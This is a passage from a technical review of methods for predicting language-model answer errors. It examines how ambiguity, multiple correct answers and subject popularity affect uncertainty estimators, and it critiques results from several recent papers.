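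If only one answer is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. A wide spread then always means the model is missing knowledge. For example, a model that divides its probability evenly among four answers gives the right one at most 0.25. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because it may be confidently wrong, but a good model can't be confidently wrong very often. Suppose a model's average loss (the average of −log p for the right answer) is 0.5, and it puts at least 99% of its probability on one answer for 80% of questions. Each confident mistake adds at least 4.6 to the total loss, so the model can make such mistakes on at most 11% of all questions. At least 86% of its confident answers must therefore be right.

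Neither argument works when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p alone can separate the two kinds of uncertainty for such questions. For any distribution p over K answers, the epistemic part is zero if the true distribution equals p, but at least log K if all the true probability is on the answer least likely under p. An estimator that uses only p gives the same score in both cases.

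To test real estimators, Tomov and colleagues estimated p* by counting how often questions and answers occur together in text. For the *Frozen* question, they counted Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. The estimators performed close to random on two datasets built this way, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

That result concerns distance from p*, not error prediction. A model that answers "Elsa" 98% of the time and "Anna" 2% of the time has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.67 by this measure, while a model that matches the counts has none. Yet both models are always right if the grader accepts either name. The counts are also only a rough guide to the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids such estimates by simulating cases whose exact probabilities can be calculated, but its tasks are yes-or-no predictions, such as whether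 a company will default on its debt.

### How the grader treats valid answers

The spread of sampled answers still helps predict errors on ambiguous questions. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM model on AmbigQA, a dataset built from Natural Questions queries. Annotators wrote out the different readings of the ambiguous queries and gave an answer for each. PaLM wrote down one reading of the question, then answered it. The confidence score was the share of ten sampled answers that matched the model's main answer.

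| Confidence score | AUROC, unambiguous Natural Questions | AUROC, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.843 | 0.731 |
| Share of matching samples | 0.830 | 0.821 |

Ambiguity hardly affected the share of matching samples but did much more damage to the answer's probability. The method may have caused part of that damage, because the model's text for ambiguous questions included an interpretation of varying length, and length also affects the text's probability.

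In these figures, an answer counts as right if it fits any of the annotated readings. Cole and colleagues also used a stricter rule, which required the answer to fit the annotated reading closest to the one the model had written down. On AmbigQA, the stricter rule lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 41.9% and the AUROC of matching samples from 0.821 to 0.812. The choice of rule mattered more on SituatedQA, whose questions depend on a date or a place. For its date questions, AUROC fell only from 0.797 to 0.784, but the share of questions the system could answer with 80% accuracy fell from 13.5% to 2.4%.

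Neither rule checks whether the answer fits what the user meant. If a question has two equally common readings and the model always picks the same one, about half of the people who ask it will get an answer to the wrong question, even if the grader always marks that answer correct. An ambiguity label could therefore justify lowering the predicted error under one rule and raising it under another.

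Cole and colleagues also tried to predict ambiguity from the model's own outputs. Their best method was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time. They suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually asks for a country, but fans in the host country may want to know the cities. They did not use predicted ambiguity to decide which questions to answer.

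### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty with clarifications

More information about the model can get around Tomov and colleagues' proof, which covers only estimators that use the answers to the original question. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a language model write several clarifications C of a question X. The answering model then answers each clarified version, and its uncertainty splits into two parts:

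H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average of H(Y | X, C)

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the answer and the clarification, which measures how much the answer depends on how the question is read. Hou and colleagues treat it as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed.

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. One model always answers "A" to the first and "B" to the second, while another answers "A" or "B" at random to both. Sampling answers to the original question gives a 50–50 split for both models, with an entropy of 0.69. With clarifications, all 0.69 goes into the first term for the consistent model and into the second term for the random one.

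The method depends on good clarifications. Hou and colleagues tested whether the first term could identify ambiguous questions in a sample of 200 questions from AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 as the answering model.

| Signal | AUROC for ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 |
| Asking the model whether the question is ambiguous | 0.550 |
| Clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 |
| Clarifications from GPT-4 | 0.717 |
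| Clarifications from the dataset's annotators | 0.898 |

The evidence for error prediction is more limited. On 200 items from Natural Questions, Hou and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy and 0.704 for asking the model how confident it was. With so few questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. The test used total uncertainty, with rephrased questions in place of clarifications, so it doesn't show whether removing the aleatoric part improves error prediction.

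### Five models and six estimators

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested this more directly by giving error predictors an ambiguity label or a predicted probability of ambiguity. For each question, they took one main answer and ten samples from the model and computed six uncertainty estimates. Semantic entropy and SAR were among them, and the other four were:

- maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is one minus the probability of the most probable sampled answer
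- semantic energy, which replaces the probabilities in semantic entropy with the model's raw scores
- CoCoA, which combines confidence in the main answer with how much the samples differ from it
- mutual information from repeated prompting, which tests whether the model's answers change when earlier answers are added to the prompt

The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B, a "Spectrum" version of each that was tuned to give more varied answers, and A²Search-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to handle ambiguous questions.

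Human annotators labelled the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, and a Qwen model labelled those in TriviaQA. The paper says that about 16% of TriviaQA is ambiguous, but its accuracy figures imply that the Qwen model labelled about 48% of the questions ambiguous. The 48% follows from Qwen3-14B's accuracy, which was 67.5% on the questions labelled ambiguous, 75.9% on the others and 71.9% overall. The TriviaQA labels may therefore include many questions that are not clearly ambiguous.

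The error predictors use the ambiguity signal in two ways. The gated model has separate experts for ambiguous and unambiguous questions, and the penalty model adds a multiple of the ambiguity to the error score. Each model has one version that uses the true labels and another that uses predicted probabilities. The table gives PRR for predictors that use all six estimators, with AlignScore as the grader.

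| Dataset and model | No ambiguity | Gated, true | Gated, predicted | Penalty, true | Penalty, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AmbigQA** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.632 | 0.651 | 0.633 | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| Spectrum-Llama | 0.461 | 0.483 | 0.462 | 0.450 | 0.457 |
| Spectrum-Qwen | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.560 | 0.536 | 0.556 |
| A²Search-7B | 0.543 | 0.573 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.580 |
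| **TriviaQA** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.839 | 0.850 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
| Spectrum-Llama | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 0.823 | 0.836 |
| Spectrum-Qwen | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.858 |
| A²Search-7B | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.773 |

Gating with true labels helped all five models on AmbigQA, by 0.019 on average. Predicted ambiguity helped Qwen3-14B and A²Search-7B but made almost no difference to the other three. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gated model gained 0.001 and the penalty model lost 0.012. Qwen3-14B and A²Search-7B also gained the most from predicted ambiguity on TriviaQA.

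The paper's main results table covers only Qwen3-14B, so the results look better there than across the full set of models. Even for Qwen3-14B, the gains look smaller in AUROC. The best predicted version raised AUROC from 0.780 to 0.783 on AmbigQA and from 0.861 to 0.872 on TriviaQA.

Adding a penalty based on the true label lowered PRR in nine of the ten rows. Unlike gating, a penalty can't change how much the uncertainty score counts in each group, which may be why gating did better on AmbigQA.

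### Does uncertainty work less well on ambiguous questions?

Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue for gating on the grounds that uncertainty predicts errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Their AlignScore results support this. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the predictor with all six estimators had an AUROC of 0.846 on unambiguous questions and 0.754 on ambiguous ones. For A²Search-7B, the AUROCs were 0.826 and 0.732.

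The difference in AUROC between unambiguous and ambiguous questions depends heavily on the grader. When Gemma-2-2B judged the answers, Llama's AUROCs were much closer, at 0.812 on unambiguous questions and 0.784 on ambiguous ones. For A²Search-7B the order reversed, with 0.748 on unambiguous questions and 0.772 on ambiguous ones. Some of the lower performance on ambiguous questions may therefore come from AlignScore, which requires answers to match the reference more closely.

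The average gain from gating with true labels on AmbigQA was also about half as large with the Gemma judge, at 0.009 PRR. But it was still positive for all five models, so human ambiguity labels do seem to help slightly.

Gating had much less to correct on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B's AUROC under AlignScore was 0.863 on unambiguous questions and 0.855 on ambiguous ones. The small gap fits the negligible gain from true labels, but it makes the larger gain from predicted ambiguity harder to explain.

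### Is the predicted ambiguity really about ambiguity?

The gains are largest when a predictor starts with only one uncertainty estimator. The next table gives PRR for Qwen3-14B with the gated model. The penalty model gives similar results with predicted ambiguity, such as a PRR of 0.761 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA.

| Estimator | AmbigQA: alone | True | Predicted | TriviaQA: alone | True | Predicted |
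|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoA | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.753 | 0.752 | 0.773 |
| SAR | 0.525 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.735 | 0.739 | 0.773 |
| MSP | 0.483 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Semantic energy | 0.392 | 0.460 | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.778 |
| Mutual information | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
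| All six | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

The results for mutual information on TriviaQA are the clearest sign that something besides ambiguity is involved. Adding true ambiguity labels lowered PRR slightly, from 0.204 to 0.196, while adding predicted ambiguity raised it to 0.568. The prediction raised PRR at least as much within each group, from −0.02 to 0.56 among unambiguous questions and from 0.00 to 0.55 among ambiguous ones. All the questions in a group have the same true label, so the prediction must be separating right from wrong answers by something other than true ambiguity.

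The ambiguity model predicts errors better than it predicts ambiguity. Its AUROC for identifying TriviaQA questions labelled ambiguous was only 0.62. Mutual information alone had an AUROC of just 0.54 for predicting errors, but combining it with the ambiguity model's output raised this to 0.74. The true ambiguity label alone would reach about 0.55, judging by the language model's accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

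If this weak classifier's mistakes were unrelated to whether the answer was right, it would keep less than a twentieth of the true label's gain in Brier score, by the reasoning in the section on classifier mistakes. On TriviaQA, however, it produced larger gains than the true labels for every estimator.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded probability carries more useful information than a yes-or-no label. It may, since some questions are more ambiguous than others. A classifier could also average out mistakes in the labels that the Qwen model gave to TriviaQA. But if the graded probability were the main reason, predicted ambiguity should also do better than true labels on AmbigQA when the predictor already has all six estimators. Gating with true labels did better in that setting for four of the five models.

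A simpler explanation is that the ambiguity model passes on information from other uncertainty estimators. The paper says that this model takes "the same scalar UQ [uncertainty quantification] features" as the error predictor, but not whether this means one estimator or all six. It reports only one ambiguity AUROC for each model and dataset, which suggests that the same ambiguity model was used for every row of the table. If so, the row that combines only semantic entropy with predicted ambiguity also uses information from SAR, CoCoA and the other estimators.

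The results fit this explanation. On TriviaQA, the first five estimators had PRRs between 0.641 and 0.754 alone. With predicted ambiguity in the gated model, their PRRs were between 0.758 and 0.778, closer to each other and to the 0.787 of the predictor that simply used all six estimators. Semantic entropy gained the most of these five because it had the most to gain from the other estimators.

If the ambiguity model used the answering model's hidden states, its predictions may also have contained information about errors. This could explain why adding predicted ambiguity raised Qwen3-14B's PRR on TriviaQA from 0.787 to 0.813 even when the predictor already had all six estimators.

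The paper's promised code release should show exactly which inputs the ambiguity model used. A better experiment would give all those inputs directly to the baseline error predictor. If that predictor then did as well as the gated model, ambiguity would not be the reason for the gain. Another useful control would be to train a second classifier on the same inputs to predict something irrelevant, such as whether the question has an even number of words.

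The AmbigQA and TriviaQA results are also somewhat less certain because the best of 15 settings was chosen using the test answers. If chance differences between training runs change PRR by about 0.005, the best of 15 will be about 0.009 too high on average. The baseline benefits from the same selection, so the effect on the gains may be small, but many of the gains are below 0.009.

### Pac-Man and the sonnet

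Staliūnaitė and colleagues illustrate their method with two questions. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers: 256, the total number, and 21, the number of levels before the difficulty stops rising. "How many lines are there in a sonnet?" has only one, 14. A predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance that the Pac-Man answer was wrong. The penalty model with predicted ambiguity lowered this estimate to 0.0% and estimated a 1.2% chance for the sonnet answer.

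The example shows the intended effect, but ambiguity can't explain most of the change. The ambiguity model gave the Pac-Man question a 0.53 probability of being ambiguous and the sonnet question 0.44, so it barely distinguished them. Lowering 73.8% to below 0.05% changes the log-odds by at least 8.6. If the penalty term did all of that, it would also have changed the log-odds for the sonnet question, which has only one right answer, by at least 7.2.

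A predicted error of 0.0% would also be misleading for a user who wanted to know about the difficulty and got the answer 256.

### Conflicting evidence in NCQA

NCQA contains yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources, and its ambiguous questions are those with conflicting evidence. One is whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. Both answers count as correct because the collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes" and progress in the Islamic and Carolingian worlds supports "no".

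This makes the ambiguity label almost the same as the grade. The test set has 100 questions, and the reported accuracies imply that 82 are ambiguous. AlignScore marked every model's answers to those 82 as correct. Qwen3-14B got 8 of the other 18 wrong, so the label alone would predict its errors with an AUROC of 0.95. With true labels, the gated model's PRR on all six estimators rose from 0.499 to 0.967, because the label effectively indicated which answers AlignScore would accept.

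The gain disappeared when the Gemma judge graded the answers, and gating with true labels lowered PRR for Qwen3-14B from 0.735 to 0.714. The paper's accuracy table gives identical NCQA results for the two graders, but its detailed results show different levels of error prediction within the ambiguous group. That can happen only if the judge marked some of those answers as wrong.

Predicted ambiguity gave erratic results on NCQA. With AlignScore, it raised Qwen3-14B's PRR for semantic entropy from 0.086 to 0.533 in the gated model but lowered it to −0.545 in the penalty model. With only 8 wrong answers, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.11, so the test is too small to compare these methods reliably.

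### The number of right answers

The number of right answers may be a more useful property to predict than a general ambiguity label. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built MACE, a set of 12,000 questions that each have one, two, four or six right answers, in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. The questions follow templates such as "Name one person who received" a particular award between two given years. Widening the range of years increases the number of right answers without changing the type of question.

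The table gives accuracy and average confidence, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 70B.

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| Confidence from perplexity | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Confidence stated in words | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

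When a question has more right answers, accuracy rises but confidence falls. Agreement among samples is 3 points too high when there is one right answer and 26 points too low when there are six. An error predictor given the number of right answers could correct much of this miscalibration. For most of the 15 confidence methods that Wang and colleagues tested, AUROC also fell when they mixed questions with different numbers of right answers.

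Extra answers make otherwise similar questions easier in MACE, but models do worse on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions even though the grader accepts more answers. Those questions may be harder for other reasons, such as obscure subjects or missing context. A correction fitted on one dataset could therefore make predictions worse on the other.

The problem was worse for larger models. When questions had six right answers instead of one, agreement among samples was 15.4 points lower for Llama 3.1 70B but only 5.6 points lower for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the right answers and so give different ones more often.

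Wang and colleagues' method changes the estimator and doesn't need a property classifier. It adds up the probabilities of several sampled answers, so a model that splits its probability between two likely answers still gets a high confidence score. They report better calibration than existing methods on mixed questions, and good results when there is only one right answer.

### Ambiguity depends on the model

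A question can have several right answers even if a model has learned only one of them. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 one. A model that has learned about both films may switch between the names, but one that has learned only about the 2016 film will keep answering "Scarlett Johansson", so the ambiguity adds no spread to its answers.

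Tang and colleagues use "world ambiguity" for the full set of right answers to a question and "model ambiguity" for the subset that a model can produce. AmbigQA's labels describe world ambiguity, but model ambiguity determines how much the spread of a model's answers misleads an error predictor. A classifier whose only input is the question has no information about which answers a model can produce, so it would make the same predictions for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

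CircleClar estimates the answers available to a model in three steps. It prompts the model several times to list all plausible answers, has it write a clarified question for each one, and then asks it each clarified question repeatedly. An answer stays on the list only if the model gives it often enough. This removes many invented answers, but a factual mistake can stay on the list if the model keeps repeating it.

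Tang and colleagues then tested whether different scores could identify questions with at least two right answers available to the model. CircleClar did best overall. Most of the four earlier scores, which included Hou and colleagues' clarification method, were close to chance. Those scores had done well in earlier tests of world ambiguity, so good results on AmbigQA's labels don't show that a classifier detects the ambiguity that affects a given model.

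The labels are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues found missing and incorrect readings in AmbigQA, and compiled a corrected set of 100 questions, mostly from it. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar's F1 for recovering the right answers was 74% on the corrected set and 47% on a sample of 1,000 from the original. Tang and colleagues think annotation errors probably caused the gap. Missing readings also affect error prediction, because a grader will mark a right answer wrong if it fits a reading the annotators missed.

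If a system can ask the user questions, it can use model ambiguity directly to choose its response, rather than to adjust an error score. Tang and colleagues have the system abstain if CircleClar finds no answers, answer if it finds one, and ask for clarification if it finds several. In most of their tests, this method chose the appropriate response more accurately than asking the model directly what to do.

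## Does it help to know how well known the subject is?

Language models make fewer mistakes about famous subjects than about obscure ones, but knowing how famous a subject is adds little to the model's confidence as a way to predict mistakes. In the most detailed test so far, combining confidence with the popularity of the question's subject raised the share of answers correctly classified as right or wrong from 77.1% to 77.9%. Adding a count of how often Wikipedia mentions the subject together with the model's answer raised it to 82.6%. But that count depends on the answer, so it isn't a property of the question, and looking it up comes close to checking the answer.

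### Counting how often a fact appears

A model should learn a fact better if its training text repeats the fact more often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count correlated strongly with whether a model answered correctly. But obtaining it requires searching trillions of tokens, and many companies keep their training text private.

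Researchers therefore use stand-ins from Wikipedia.

| Measure | What it counts | Needs an answer first? |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to the subject's Wikipedia page | No |
| Language links | Language editions of Wikipedia with a page on the subject | No |
| Co-occurrence | Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer | Yes |

Page views and language links can also measure the popularity of an answer, once there is one.

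These stand-ins correlate fairly well with what models have learned. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, compared page views with the average log-probability that 22 open models assigned to the tokens in each name. The rank correlation averaged 0.70, and in the Qwen2.5 family it rose from 0.51 for the smallest model to 0.85 for the largest. Page views probably work less well for subjects known mainly from specialist or non-English texts.

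Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, to study how accuracy varies with a subject's Wikipedia page views. The correlation between the two was about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for GPT-3. The correlation was weak for some kinds of question, such as those about a subject's country, which models could often guess from the name. Mallen and colleagues then had models consult Wikipedia only when page views fell below a threshold, chosen separately for each kind of question. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method without the threshold. The threshold rule used no uncertainty score, so this result doesn't show that adding popularity would improve one.

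### Popularity, accuracy and confidence

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared popularity directly with a model's confidence, which they define as the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The first version of their paper, *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, covered three models. The current version, retitled *Popular but Wrong*, covers six: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, three Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Each question asks for a single fact from Wikidata. The table gives the range across the six models.

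| Question set | What it asks for | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | The director of a film | 21–94% | 0.75–0.99 |
| Songs | The performer of a song | 12–72% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Basketball | The city where a player was born | 4–35% | 0.60–0.82 |

All six models were overconfident on all three sets. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, got 4% of the Basketball questions right, but its mean confidence was 0.79.

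Famous films tend to have famous directors, so the popularity measures overlap. Ni and colleagues separated them with partial correlations: they converted every measure to ranks, removed the part of each that the other popularity measures could predict linearly, and correlated the remainders. On Songs, co-occurrence between the subject and the right answer had the strongest link to accuracy for every model, with partial correlations of 0.21 to 0.39, compared with 0.01 to 0.23 for subject popularity. On Movies, co-occurrence (0.08 to 0.35) and subject popularity (0.09 to 0.32) had about equally strong links to accuracy, while the popularity of the right answer hardly correlated with it.

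On Basketball, the popularity of the right answer mattered most for the two small models tested, with partial correlations of 0.26 and 0.32. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model unfamiliar with a player names a well-known city, which is right more often when the player comes from one.

In a separate analysis of questions with similar co-occurrence counts, accuracy was higher when the right answer accounted for a larger share of the subject's popularity. At a fixed co-occurrence count, that would mean higher accuracy for less popular subjects, which conflicts with the positive partial correlations. The conflict probably arises because each comparison group covered a wide range of counts, so questions with a larger share also had higher counts.

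The partial correlations control for the other popularity measures but not for the model's confidence, so they don't show whether popularity adds any information beyond that confidence.

Confidence rises with subject popularity. In the first version of the paper, subject popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and question set. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that a familiar subject can make a model confident even when it doesn't know the answer. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven because each answer is scored only as right or wrong, which limits how strongly accuracy can correlate with popularity. If a share p of the answers is right, the rank correlation between accuracy and a measure without ties can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)). For ChatGPT on Movies, where about 95% of the answers were right, the limit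 is 0.39.

### Are wrong answers more popular?

When a model gets a question wrong, its answer is often more popular than the right one. Ni and colleagues report how often this happens for the five models other than ChatGPT.

| Share of wrong answers that | Movies | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more popular than the right answer | 48–64% | 44–60% | 69–79% |
| co-occur more often with the subject | 5–10% | 9–16% | 33–47% |

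The first row would be near 50% if wrong answers were on average as popular as right ones, and only Basketball is clearly above that. The second row is more informative for Movies and Songs, because Wikipedia rarely links a film or song more closely to the wrong name than to the right one.

Popular answers are not generally more likely to be wrong. On Movies and Songs, every model's right answers had a higher median popularity than its wrong answers. On Basketball, ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular. The cities it named had pages in a median of 186 language editions when it was wrong and 132 when it was right. An error predictor would have to learn separately for each kind of question whether popularity makes an answer more or less likely to be right.

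Popularity could still help detect wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Among wrong answers, confidence tended to rise with the answer's popularity or its co-occurrence with the subject, even with the other signals held fixed. On Basketball, this trend was absent or reversed.

### The calibrator and its results

Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether a language model's answer is right from four inputs: the model's confidence, the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the model's answer, and how often the subject and answer appear together. For each of the 18 combinations of model and question set, they trained a separate network on half of the answers and tested it on the other half.

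Besides ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, they report a measure called Alignment. For each answer it is

Alignment = 1 − |correct − judgement|

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judgement is 1 if the score is above a cut-off chosen on the training answers, and 0 otherwise. Average Alignment is therefore the share of answers that the cut-off sorts correctly. In the first version's correlation analysis, the same name refers to a measure that uses the confidence itself in place of the judgement.

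The calibrator raised average Alignment from 77.08% to 83.72%. The table compares the other two main results with those of isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the confidence and uses no popularity data.

| | Raw confidence | Isotonic regression | Calibrator with popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.356 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers | 0.765 | 0.305 | 0.254 |

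Recalibration alone accounts for all of the improvement in ECE and 90% of the fall in confidence in wrong answers. The remaining fall, from 0.305 to 0.254, still suggests that the calibrator is better. For a perfectly calibrated score, the mean confidence in wrong answers equals the Brier score divided by the share of wrong answers. So if both methods are close to calibrated, the calibrator's Brier score is about 17% lower.

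The paper also includes the baseline needed for such a test, a network trained on confidence alone. Adding co-occurrence to the inputs lowered ECE only from 0.052 to 0.050, but it raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, so it improved the ranking of answers.

Alignment also depends on ranking, so recalibration has little effect on it. Temperature scaling, which rescales confidence without changing the order of the answers, changed Alignment by at most 0.3 percentage points in any of the 18 combinations. Nearly all of the 6.6-point gain must therefore come from the popularity data.

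### The subject or the answer?

Only the subject's popularity is a question property. The other two inputs depend on the model's answer, so they can help to choose between two answers to the same question, which a question property cannot do. The next table gives Alignment in per cent, averaged over the six models. The last column gives the paper's own averages, which differ by up to 0.1 from the averages calculated from the per-model figures.

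| Inputs | Movies | Songs | Basketball | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Confidence and subject popularity | 83.2 | 82.3 | 68.3 | 77.9 |
| Confidence and answer popularity | 82.7 | 81.7 | 71.7 | 78.7 |
| Confidence and co-occurrence | 89.5 | 88.7 | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| All four | 91.5 | 87.9 | 71.9 | 83.7 |

Adding subject popularity raised alignment by 0.8 points on average. Alignment rose in 12 of the 18 combinations and fell in 5, four of them on Basketball. Some test sets were small. Qwen2.5 7B got only 147 Songs questions right, which left about 147 test answers after balancing, so its 1.3-point fall there is a difference of two answers. The ablations add the popularity measures one at a time or all together, so they don't show how much subject popularity contributes once the calibrator has the other two measures.

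Co-occurrence gave most of the gain. Ni and colleagues show that it adds information beyond the model's confidence. They sorted each model's answers into four groups by confidence and compared right with wrong answers inside each group. On Movies, right answers appeared with the subject in 10 to 16 more Wikipedia articles on average than wrong answers did. On Basketball the difference was only 2 to 4 articles, but right answers were more popular by 14 to 43 language editions. This matches the ablations, in which answer popularity helped most on Basketball.

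Co-occurrence works well on Movies and Songs because it is a rough fact check. Wikipedia's article on a film normally names the director, so a right answer will almost always appear with the film in at least one article, while an invented one often won't. On Movies, right answers appeared with the film in a median of 9 to 24 articles, and wrong answers in a median of 0 to 2. Co-occurrence alone sorted 87.7% of the Movies answers correctly, compared with 81.9% for confidence. A system that can search Wikipedia for this count could also read the film's article, which would give it better evidence.

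The results also depend on how Ni and colleagues built the test sets. If a model got less than 25% or more than 75% of a set right, they dropped answers from the larger class until half were right. This prevents a method from scoring well by always guessing the more common outcome, but it also changes the probability that an answer is right. ChatGPT got 94% of the Movies questions right, so an answer with a calibrated 50% chance of being right in the balanced set has a 94% chance in the original one. In the paper's first version, which apparently didn't balance this set, adding the three popularity measures raised the share of ChatGPT's Movies answers correctly classified as right or wrong from 95.95% to only 96.37%. Calling every answer right would have scored about 95%. The current version also includes tests on the original mix of answers.

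Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, found similarly modest gains using real training data. They counted how often word sequences from the question and the answer occurred in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. Counts from the question predicted errors with an AUROC of only about 0.6 on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and had no measurable link to errors on CoQA, where the model is given a passage containing the answer. Answers that were very frequent in the training data were often wrong.

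On balanced test sets, the best classifier using only the answer's log-probability classified 77.6% of TriviaQA answers correctly, and adding question counts, answer counts and the question's log-probability raised this to 78.1%. On Natural Questions the rise was larger, from 64.2% to 73.3%, but results varied so much between the five runs that this difference has a standard error of about 6 points. The classifiers received the question and answer counts together, so the gains can't be attributed to the question.

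### Asking the model how familiar it is

Ni and colleagues also tried replacing the Wikipedia measures with the model's own ratings, from 1 to 10, of its familiarity with the subject, the answer and the relation between them. Combining all three ratings with confidence gave an average Alignment of 79.0%, which is 1.9 points higher than confidence alone but less than a third of the gain from the Wikipedia measures. For ChatGPT on Movies, the ratings lowered Alignment from 78.6% to 75.2%. In the first version, adding examples of rated subjects to the prompt didn't help.

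The ratings require extra model calls, which a system could instead use to sample more answers. Agreement among sampled answers alone had an average Alignment of 76.7%, slightly below token probability. On Songs, however, it reached 83.5%, the same as confidence with all three ratings. Ni and colleagues added popularity only to token probability, so it is unclear whether popularity would improve a sampling-based estimator.

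### Newer models and harder questions

Popularity still matters for much newer models, though mainly because they have trouble recalling rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article, and as recalled if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning narrowed that gap from 21 points to 12.5.

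An error predictor for such a model could therefore need a different correction depending on whether the model reasons before answering. Calderon and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty. If the model is also less confident about rare facts, popularity may add nothing to an uncertainty estimate. Their questions, like those of Ni and colleagues, ask for single facts.

Abdallah and colleagues turned 874 MuSiQue questions, which each combine several facts, into multiple-choice questions and varied the popularity of the wrong options. Replacing random wrong options with the most popular ones available lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For four smaller open models, accuracy stayed about the same or rose, perhaps because some famous names were obviously irrelevant. The study provides some evidence that popular wrong answers can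 mislead fairly recent models on harder questions, but it too varied the popularity of the answers rather than that of the question's subject.

Across the 22 open models, mean confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Part of this fall comes from the test's design, because in several of its arrangements the most popular option is never the right one. Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the probability of popular options, but the same problem affects its results. The correction raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points for eight models when all the wrong options were more popular than the right one, an arrangement in which always choosing the least popular option would get every question right.

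## Do the gains survive stronger baselines and new datasets?

Question properties add little to a baseline that already combines several uncertainty estimators, and a link between a property and errors learned on one dataset can mislead an error predictor on another. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) gave a classifier five uncertainty scores and 27 features of each question and its documents. Averaged over six datasets, it did slightly worse than a classifier with the uncertainty scores alone. Classifiers that use the whole question instead of a few named properties have brought larger gains, but these also depend on the dataset.

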